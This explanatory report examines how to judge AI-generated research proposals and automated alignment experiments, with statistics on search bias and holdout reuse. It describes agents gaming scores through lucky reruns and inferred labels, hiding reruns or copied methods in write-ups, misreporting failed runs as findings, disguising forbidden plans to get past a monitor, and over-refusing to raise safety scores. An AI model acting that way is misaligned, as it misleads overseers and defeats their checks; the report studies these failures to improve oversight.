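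The first reviewers often assumed the method would work. Once there were results, reviewers noticed small improvements, missing comparisons and high computing requirements. This is a better explanation than the possibility that the researchers spoiled the AI ideas while carrying them out. The researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one in six of the AI projects and none of the human ones, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. Reviewers also judged the two groups about equally faithful to the original ideas.

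These scores measure quality rather than truth, so we can't use them to estimate p. But they do show that an expert's opinion of an untested idea may be a poor guide to how good the finished project will be. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas, the more exciting reviewers found an idea beforehand, the less exciting they tended to find the finished project.

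### What newer models can do

Models have since become much better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from programming. The model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model then decides what to try next. There are eight tasks, including one on making models resist adversarial prompts, and each run has 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

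They measured how much computing a model needed to match that standard. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

This is good evidence that a current model can search efficiently when it has a clear score to aim for. It is weaker evidence about alignment hypotheses, many of which have no such score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and removed the validation data, and the multiplier for Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had not done the harder version. TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, whereas a laboratory with 500 proposals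 has to judge which problems are worth the effort.

The models' ideas were mostly combinations of known methods. Another model sorted 540 of the submissions by novelty and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts produced none either, so the lack of novelty may be due more to the tasks and their 40-hour budget than to AI. This is not necessarily bad for the laboratory, since a sensible combination of working methods may have a higher p than a completely new idea.

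Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, has tested models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, October 2026) described a trial of six models on 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. The models were good at suggesting research directions but worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run.

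Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model choose between its own proposals and a person's. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about level on Epoch's general index of capabilities. This suggests that a general benchmark is a poor substitute for a model's record on the kind of work in question.

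The closest thing to a success rate comes from *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026). Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. A separate agent then attempted all of them, including those the models had ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results. They rated 194 experiments (47 percent) as sound, valuable and new. Of these, they rated 73 (18 percent of the total) as also non-obvious and going beyond the paper the model had started from. An experiment can be valuable even if its hypothesis is false, so neither percentage is an estimate of p. A company that wants to know p for alignment proposals has to measure it itself.

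### Hidden copying

An AI proposal may be an existing idea in new words. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research proposals. The experts found that 24 percent of the proposals paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it without credit. A reviewer who isn't looking for copying could easily score such a proposal as novel.

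Newer models also reuse existing work with little or no acknowledgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, whose training data did not include the paper, each had 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the paper's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Both models barely acknowledged existing work in their write-ups, even where their own reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, built its method from a partial copy of the paper's technique and did not mention it.

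The same experiment shows one way bias can enter a record. Both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5's reasoning described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. This was one task with one target paper, but a company that accepted such write-ups without checking them would have a large u, the bias term in Ioannidis's formula.

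Uncredited copies of published methods can make a model seem better at producing original ideas than it is. Suppose ten of a model's 50 proposals work, but eight of those ten are copies and the other 42 proposals are original. The model's overall success rate is 20 percent, but only two of its 42 original proposals work, or about 5 percent. A laboratory that applies the 20 percent figure to the model's next original proposal will set its threshold much too loosely. It should therefore search the literature before testing, and compare methods step by step, because a paraphrase will not share the original's wording. If someone has already published the method with good results, the proposal may be more likely to work than a new idea, and the laboratory may not need to test it at all.

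### Predictions and pilot runs

A laboratory that cannot test all the proposals needs a way to rank them. It could ask experts, ask a model to predict the results, or run small pilot experiments.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. With a tool for finding related papers, the model was right on 77 percent of the test pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4 percent and human experts scored 48.9 percent. It was right 63.6 percent of the time on unpublished ideas, which are closer to what a laboratory has to choose between.

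Predicting the size of a result is harder than picking the better of two ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment, plus the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores, and asked them to predict that experiment's score. Across 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess (that the next score would equal the last one) and the smallest error that random variation would allow. If the current trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030.

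Proposing an experiment does not seem to make a model better at predicting whether the experiment will work. In Kanke's study, the proposing agents' forecasts beat a base rate, but were not measurably more accurate than forecasts from a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the planned experiments. The agents' top choices matched the auditors' favorite more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they matched it more often than the first experiment each agent wrote down.

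AI rankings can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which proposals are presented. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering decisions and found that swapping the options changed many models' answers. It therefore counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders. A laboratory can likewise have the model compare each pair of proposals in both orders and treat the pair as tied if the answer changes.

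Polished writing may also mislead judges. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with untested rewrites of them. In ten cases, a judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite, and access to related literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better ideas, but the researchers had revised their versions in response to evidence that the judge could not see.

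Pilot runs provide empirical evidence, and how much they help depends on the source of the proposals. Suppose a pilot costs a twentieth as much as a full test and passes 60 percent of the methods that work and 20 percent of those that don't. A laboratory with the budget for 20 full tests can either run them all on randomly chosen proposals, or spend half the budget on 200 pilots and the other half on full tests of ten proposals that passed.

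- If 2 percent of the proposals work, 20 random full tests will include 0.4 working methods on average. With the pilots, about 42 of the 200 proposals pass and 5.8 percent of those work, so the ten full tests include about 0.58.
- If 20 percent work, the random tests include 4 working methods and the pilots raise this only to about 4.3.

In this example, pilots increase the yield by over 40 percent for the weak source and by 7 percent for the strong one. They also allow a looser threshold in the full test. After passing its pilot, a proposal from the weak source has a prior of 5.8 percent instead of 2 percent, so the threshold at which 80 percent of passes are true rises from 0.4 to about 1.2 percent. This works only if the full test uses new jobs and doesn't share the pilot's faults.

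Pilots are easy to get wrong. In Epoch's October trial, Hong and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra had capped the tested models' output length so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, and had then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The strongest human experts in TasteVal first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If identical runs of the coding assistant's training differ by three percentage points in their rate of false reports, a two-point improvement in a single pilot is very weak evidence of a real effect. A few repeated runs of the unchanged assistant are therefore a good first use of the pilot budget.

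Experts can still help decide what to pilot, especially for hypotheses that no short run can test, such as a claim about how a model will behave in an emergency. They can also reject proposals with obvious technical faults. But the evidence is against basing the final ranking on their enthusiasm when a short trial is possible.

### Whether reviewers should know the source

A laboratory can hide a proposal's source from reviewers and still use the source's record as evidence, by adding it openly after they score the proposal. A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote a proposal may mark it down by some unknown amount, and if the laboratory then applies a low prior as well, it counts the source twice. The reviewer might also mark the proposal up because the model has a good reputation. Blind review keeps these reactions out of the score, so the laboratory counts the source's record only once.

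Blind scores still need correcting for the source, because the same score can mean something different depending on whether a person or a model wrote the idea. In Si and colleagues' study, choosing the ideas with the highest blind scores before testing would have favored the AI ideas, which turned out no better than the human ideas and perhaps worse.

Reviewers should score proposals without knowing their source, and someone else should then convert the scores into probabilities using each source's past results. If one in ten of a model's past proposals that scored above 5 worked, the next such proposal from that model should get a prior of 10%, even if human proposals with the same scores have a different success rate. These estimates will be rough when there are only a few results per source.

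Reviewers may recognize a model's style even in a blind review, and checking for copying sometimes requires the model's logs, which reveal the source. In the Epoch experiment, the models' reasoning showed where the ideas came from when the write-ups did not. Someone else can check for copying after the reviewers have given their scores.

### How fast a record goes stale

The old record becomes less relevant with each new model. In TasteVal, the computing multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), that randomly assigned people to speed up a training script with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours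 to match what the others achieved in eight.

Some parts of a record go out of date more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing they used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. A new model may therefore reach similar ideas much sooner without having much better ones. The share of proposals that are true is a separate measure, and it could rise slowly or even fall if a new model is better at making weak ideas look strong.

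One rough remedy is to give older results less weight. Suppose 8 of 40 proposals worked six months ago, and 3 of the first 5 from a new model work. If a result loses half its weight every three months, the old results count as 2 successes in 10. The estimate for the new model is then (2 + 3)/(10 + 5), or 33 percent, compared with 24 percent if all results count equally and 60 percent if only the new ones count. The three-month figure is a guess, since TasteVal's doubling time is for efficiency, so the laboratory should check whether a different figure would change which proposals it tests.

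If the laboratory has the resources, a better remedy is to test every new model on the same set of past problems. The problems have to stay private, or a later model may have learned the answers in training, as GPT-6 Astra apparently had in Epoch's experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks unpublished for this reason.

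## Testing an alignment method that AI agents found by search

Alignment proposals are easiest to test when a score fixed in advance measures success. Research tasks with such a score are called outcome-gradable. Anthropic published two experiments on tasks of this kind in 2026, one in April and one in August. In both, AI agents tried one alignment method after another and built on whatever raised the score. The researchers then tested some of the best-scoring methods further, and not all of them passed.

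### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment used a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train models whose work they cannot reliably judge. Researchers can imitate this now by having a weak model stand in for the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Ideally the strong model learns the task without learning the weak model's mistakes.

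The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher picks the better of two chat answers 60 percent of the time, and the student would reach 80 percent if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 65 percent with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points between those two scores, so the PGR is 0.25. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

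Because PGR divides by the gap, it magnifies chance errors when the gap is small. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points. An error of that size changes PGR by about 0.06 if the gap is 20 points and by about 0.25 if the gap is 5 points. Readers therefore need the raw accuracies to interpret a PGR.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the student had four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a separate server, which returned a PGR.

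The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. In the example above, these PGRs would put the student at 79.4 percent and 64.6 percent, respectively.

The comparison favors the agents because the two people were adjusting known methods and would have worked about 112 hours in total, assuming eight hours a day each. But whether the agents did better than people is a separate question from whether their method works.

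### Following the result to new data

A held-out test uses data or tasks that played no part in finding or choosing the method. The 0.97 comes from questions the students never trained on, some of them from different datasets. But the agents saw their score on these questions after every submission and used it to decide what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set (data for choosing between methods). The best of many such scores also tends to be too high. So the 0.97 is weak evidence of how well the method would do on chat questions the agents had received no scores for.

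The math and coding questions were a better test because the agents had not used them to find these methods. The researchers tested two of the agents' best methods on both sets of questions. They allowed themselves to adjust numerical settings but not to add or remove parts of a method. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on math. It scored 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on math but made results worse on code.

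The idea that failed on code relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those guesses are much worse for code than for math. A tester who had read the method closely could have predicted the failure. Even when a score is available, reading a method before testing it helps the tester choose the dataset on which the method is most likely to fail.

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from whether the strong model agrees, and then trains on the corrected labels. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers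 reported no result at this scale for the method with a PGR of 0.97.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the fault lay in how they asked the model for its preferences, which was crudely, as a single choice between A and B. The preferences they got were too weak to correct any labels. They may be right, and one failed trial is not strong evidence against the method. Still, it failed for much the same reason as the idea that failed on code, since both needed good judgments from the untrained strong model and did not get them.

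### How the agents gamed the score

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Some agents did this by repeating the same training with different random seeds and keeping the luckiest result. Some worked out hidden labels from how their scores changed between submissions. On the math questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding questions, agents grouped the solutions by which model had written them and learned which groups tended to be right, or they ran the code to see whether it worked.

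Running the code counts as reward hacking here, even though it gives correct answers and a programmer would be right to do it. The researchers wanted to learn how a weak teacher can train a strong student, and a method that runs the code provides no information about that.

The researchers had not predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. They ran the main search on the chat questions because those were the hardest to game.

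The researchers included an out-of-distribution test, which uses data of a different kind from the training data. This is a standard defense against methods that exploit quirks of one dataset, but some of the shortcuts on math and code passed it. For code, the training problems were easy to medium and the test problems were harder ones from the same collection, which may not be different enough to expose a shortcut.

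Suppose model A wrote half of the solutions and 75 percent of them are right, while model B wrote the other half and 25 percent of them are right. A method that accepts everything from A and rejects everything from B has 75 percent accuracy without assessing any code. If 70 percent of A's solutions and 30 percent of B's are right on harder problems, this shortcut still has 70 percent accuracy there. Its accuracy falls to 50 percent only on a dataset where authorship doesn't predict correctness, such as one where a single model wrote all the solutions and half of them are right.

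An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data. The transfer from chat to math was a more demanding test, because a quirk in how people rate chat answers is unlikely to help check math. Wen and colleagues recommend using several domains during the search and then testing the result on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures and one score

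The August experiment was much larger. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all, and each method was allowed about 30 minutes of training on a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

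The new design closed several of the loopholes from April. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and a separate evaluator returned only overall scores, so the agents could not work out individual labels. Before training, an AI monitor read the code for each method and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

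closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

It then combined the n benchmarks with a geometric mean:

overall score = (closed₁ × closed₂ × … × closedₙ)^(1/n)

If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, its score is the geometric mean, 43 percent, rather than the ordinary average, 63 percent. A method that closes 50 percent on all three scores higher, at 50 percent. Any method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero, so agents can't succeed by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The best methods' scores ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking by the small model, with 82 percent for deception.

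Chen and colleagues consider this kind of work comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". That is true of each decision during the search, but people chose the benchmarks and checked each one by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses. If 5 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a sample of 25 has a 28 percent chance of containing no errors. Language models grade some of the benchmarks, and they can also make mistakes.

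Before training, each agent wrote a short paper explaining its method and why it should work, without any results. The system then froze the text, and another monitor checked that the code matched it, so the agent couldn't change its account of the method to suit the outcome. This is a limited kind of prediction, because the agent had designed the method knowing how earlier ones had scored.

### What the capability check allowed through

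Training that makes a model safer can also make it less useful, so the researchers tested every trained model on general knowledge, grade-school math and following instructions. They rejected a method if the 95 percent confidence interval for any of the three scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

This check detects only large losses. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts, so each interval extended roughly six points either way, and two intervals would stop overlapping only after a drop of about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though their instruction-following scores all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The method that reduced reward hacking passed even though its math score fell by 10 points.

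All ten methods lowered the instruction-following score, though none of the drops is statistically significant alone. If each method were as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and the results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. The results are not fully independent, because several methods started from the same model and all used the same prompts, but a real loss is still a better explanation than chance.

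A stricter check would set the largest loss the company can accept, say three points, and reject a method unless the data rule out a larger one. With scores near 70 percent, estimating the change to within three points takes about 1,800 prompts per model if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would usually take fewer prompts.

The abstract of the first release described the methods as "preserving general capability". In a later version, Chen and colleagues changed this to "largely preserving", which fits the numbers better. They also added that the human researchers' methods were "one-shot" and revised the descriptions of a few benchmarks, but the main results stayed the same. Anthropic's summary of the study used a stronger phrase than either version, "without degrading capabilities", which the data do not support.

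### The hidden benchmark

For each failure, the researchers also held out one benchmark, in files that the agents' software had no permission to read. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark.

However, the researchers chose the method for the later tests from the leading few by taking the one that scored best on the hidden benchmark. As Chen and colleagues point out, the benchmark served as a validation set for that choice, and only the later tests were fully held out.

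The researchers also required each hidden benchmark to test for the same fault as the visible ones, in a new setting. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark was a set of unseen games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimizing. A model that lies under pressure has a different fault from one that follows an instruction to lie, and fixing one may not fix the other. Passing a hidden benchmark therefore supports a claim about one kind of deception or power seeking, not the whole category.

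A side experiment shows how a single hidden benchmark can mislead. A team of agents optimized only one prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap there and 69.4 percent on the hidden benchmark. But on the two other benchmarks that the main search had used, the method closed 2.0 percent and −11.9 percent, where the negative figure means that it made the model worse. A laboratory that had checked only the hidden benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the method worked against prompt injection in general.

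The researchers found the same weakness with jailbreaks. Three teams each optimized for a different benchmark, and all three made progress on the one they chose. When the researchers tested each team's best method on three benchmarks it had not been optimized for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. They advise optimizing for as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to know in advance which one will lead to a method that generalizes.

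### Audits and larger models

The next test used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test to try to provoke bad behavior. A judge model then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The agents' methods made the small models safer on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

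The improvement varied far more in the audit than on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the best method closed 79 percent of the gap on the benchmarks, and the audit score of the selected method fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86 percent of the way to a perfect 1. For deception, the benchmark figure was 82 percent, but the audit score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 percent of the way. The audit percentages are rough because they come from a ten-point rating scale, but a company that saw only the benchmarks would have thought the two results were about equally good.

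Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods for these two failures. For deception, a method in the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, no worse than the winner. A method near the bottom, whose benchmark score was small but positive, scored 8.1 in the audit, significantly worse than the untrained model. The pattern is tentative because they audited only four methods per failure, but it suggests that a tiny gain on the benchmarks is no evidence of greater safety, and that a company choosing between two leading methods should not put much weight on which has the higher benchmark score.

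The researchers also applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the hidden benchmark persisted, so the methods probably didn't depend on an oddity of one small model. But the largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, which is still small, and the April result shows that a method can fail on a commercial model after doing well on a small one.

In two further runs, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once. They optimized the audit score directly, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The runs also showed that a model can look safer by refusing more requests. On the smaller model, the submission with the highest score, 48.0, refused too many harmless requests. The best submission to pass every check scored 21.6. The checks rejected 73 submissions,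 69 of which failed the refusal check.

The run closest to commercial practice used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap on the audit, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4, but the 65 percent, like April's 0.97, is a score on the same test that guided the search. A fair comparison with the released model would need an audit that was not used in developing either model.

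### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

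The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents had about 150 attempts for most of the failures. At a pace of 150 attempts in 48 hours, the agents would make about 20 even in 6.4 hours. Anthropic's summary compares the agents' average result on deception, 85 percent across several runs, with an average of 20 percent for the human ideas. This compares the best method from each search with a typical single idea. The best human idea for deception closed about 68 percent of the gap, while the best method in the agents' main run closed 82 percent.

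The study therefore does not establish that the agents have better ideas than people, but it does show that agents with a score to aim for can overtake an expert's single attempt within a day. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. To compare the ideas themselves, one could score only each agent's first method, or let the people see their results and try again.

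The researchers then started thirty runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as thirty that started without one. Giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In April, by contrast, giving each agent its own vague direction had helped a lot. Nine agents without such directions soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR of less than three times the human baseline.

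All the agents began by reading published research, most of it by people, so the August result does not show that human ideas are useless. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. Because the starting points were this similar and 150 scored attempts followed, it is not surprising that the origin of the first idea made no measurable difference.

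### Cheating in the August runs

After each run, an AI monitor read the agents' work, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever the monitor flagged. This process found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent had retrained the same model hoping to get a better score by chance, which the new design had not prevented. In ten, the agent had made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and none became a winning method.

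The 2.4 percent covers only the cheating that the monitor found. If the monitor missed four in ten cases, the true total would be 65 cases, or about 4 percent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehavior in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might be able to tamper with the scoring.

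### The order of the tests

The two experiments suggest a sequence of tests for any method found by search. The table applies this sequence to the reward meant to stop the coding assistant from reporting tests it never ran.

| Test | For the coding assistant | What a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with new random seeds | Train several more copies and compare their rates of false reports | A lucky run |
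| New data of the same kind | Use programming jobs on which the agent never received a score | Tuning to the original jobs |
| Data from a different source | Use other programming languages and other testing software | A shortcut in how someone built the original jobs |
| Side effects | Check whether it still completes its jobs and whether it refuses more | A gain that comes from refusing or from lost skill |
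| Open-ended audit | Have an auditor invent long jobs with deadlines and impatient users | A fix that works only in the benchmark's format |
| Production model | Repeat the training on the model that the company sells | A fix that works only on small models |

One reason for this order is cost. Suppose ten methods remain, and testing each one costs 1 unit on new data, 5 on data from a different source and 100 on the production model. If six methods fail on the new data and two more fail on the data from a different source, the three rounds of testing cost 10 + 20 + 200 = 230 units. Testing all ten on the production model would cost 1,000.

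Testing in this order also makes failures easier to explain. When the April method failed on Sonnet 4, the researchers had changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so they could only guess which was responsible. If a method has already passed on new data and on a somewhat larger model, a later failure has fewer possible explanations.

Testing on small models first can eliminate methods that need a capable model. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) mostly failed on their small models, but they think some might work on larger ones. A laboratory could reserve part of its production budget for a few methods that failed the early tests because they need a more capable model.

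The tests are the same whether a person or an AI found the method. To know which data still count as new, the tester needs a list of the data and scores that were available during the search, but nothing else about the method's history.

### What a benchmark gain leaves open

A method could pass all six tests and still leave the coding assistant unsafe for some uses. Tests can miss rare failures. If the assistant makes one false report in every 10,000 jobs, a test with 1,000 jobs has a 90 percent chance of finding none. Some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Agents that search by score cannot work on these failures.

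A model may also behave better during a test because it recognizes the test. In the runs on larger models, the researchers rejected methods that made models more likely to write that they were being tested. This check is useful but misses models that recognize the test without mentioning it.

The improvement also may not last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If the company later uses such training to help its assistant finish more programming jobs, and the training rewards reports of success, the false reports could return. The company would therefore have to repeat the tests on the version it plans to release.

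## Correcting a result for the search behind it

Suppose an agent tries 150 versions of the new reward for the coding assistant and none has any effect, so the assistant still makes false reports on 10 percent of jobs. The agent tests each version on a separate sample of 1,000 jobs, so each measured rate has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the 150 measured rates will on average be about 2.6 standard errors below the true rate, and that version will seem to cut false reports to about 7.5 percent.

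If the agent had tried only one version, a useless reward would have scored 7.5 percent or better less than half a percent of the time. This probability is the result's p-value, the chance of a result at least this favorable if there is no real effect. (From here on, p stands for the p-value, not the share of a source's proposals that are true.) The best of 150 useless versions would score 7.5 percent or better about half the time. The same score is therefore good evidence if the agent tried one version, but almost no evidence if it is the best of 150.

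The bias in the top score grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 1.5 standard errors for 10 attempts to 3.2 for 1,000. Testing every version on the same jobs reduces it, because an unusually easy set of jobs raises all the scores together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 150 scores is about 1.9 standard errors too high. Real differences between the versions also reduce the bias. If the true rates vary as much as the chance errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. Choosing the method with the top score is therefore reasonable, but that score tends to overstate how good the method is.

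### Planning the analysis or collecting new data

The simplest remedy is to choose one version and one analysis before seeing any results. This works only if the plan settles every decision, such as which jobs to exclude, and it means giving up the search. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) point out in *Inference After Coding Agents* that a prompt specifying the whole analysis would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful as analysts.

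A company can instead choose a list of 150 versions in advance and require each to pass at a threshold of 5 percent divided by 150, or about 0.03 percent. This is the Bonferroni correction. It keeps the chance of passing at least one useless version at or below 5 percent, even if the scores are correlated. Keeping the power at 0.8 takes about three times as many jobs per version. The correction fails if the agent designs its twentieth version after seeing how the first nineteen scored. The list would have to include every version the agent would have tried if the scores had come out differently, and nobody knows what all of those versions are.

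A held-out test on new jobs avoids the problem but means splitting the data. If a company has only 1,000 jobs and sets half aside for the final test, that test's standard error is about 41 percent larger than if it used all 1,000. The company also has to avoid using the new jobs to choose. If it tests ten equally good finalists on them and reports the top score, that score is again biased upward, by 1.5 standard errors.

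### Reusing a test set

Most developers test on the same data many times. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can be safe if the agent learns very little each time. Its program, Thresholdout, controls the agent's access to the test set, or holdout. The agent can use the training data freely. When it submits a method, the program compares the method's scores on the training data and the holdout. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as one point plus random noise, the program returns the training score, and the agent learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

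The proof assumes that the test cases are independent draws from one source. Under that assumption, the number of methods the agent can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the agent overfits only a limited number of times.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose a company wants a 95 percent probability that the answers on all 150 methods are within five points of the truth, and allows a budget of ten. The theorem's constants then require a holdout of about 58 million jobs. If the company had fixed the 150 methods in advance, a standard bound would require about 1,700. Much less data may be enough in practice, because the proof covers even the most damaging choice of queries, but the company would then have no guarantee.

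Dwork and colleagues also describe a more restrictive procedure, SparseValidate, which gives only yes-or-no answers and stops after a set number of yeses. This limits how many different sequences of answers the agent could receive, and so how far it can adapt to the holdout. For example, the agent might ask whether each of up to 150 versions of the reward beats the unchanged assistant's known rate by at least five points, with the program stopping after the third yes. There are about 563,000 possible sequences of answers. Allowing for all of them, about 4,250 jobs are enough to keep the chance that any useless version passes below 5 percent. For a list of versions fixed in advance, about 1,600 jobs are enough.

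Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt applied a similar idea to public leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015). Their leaderboard shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A competitor therefore learns nothing from small, lucky gains. A server that returns an exact score after every submission, as in Anthropic's April experiment, lacks this protection.

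### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Continuing a search until the result looks good can also bias the result. If a company checks an ordinary p-value after every hundred jobs and stops the first time it falls below 5 percent, a useless reward will pass far more than 5 percent of the time.

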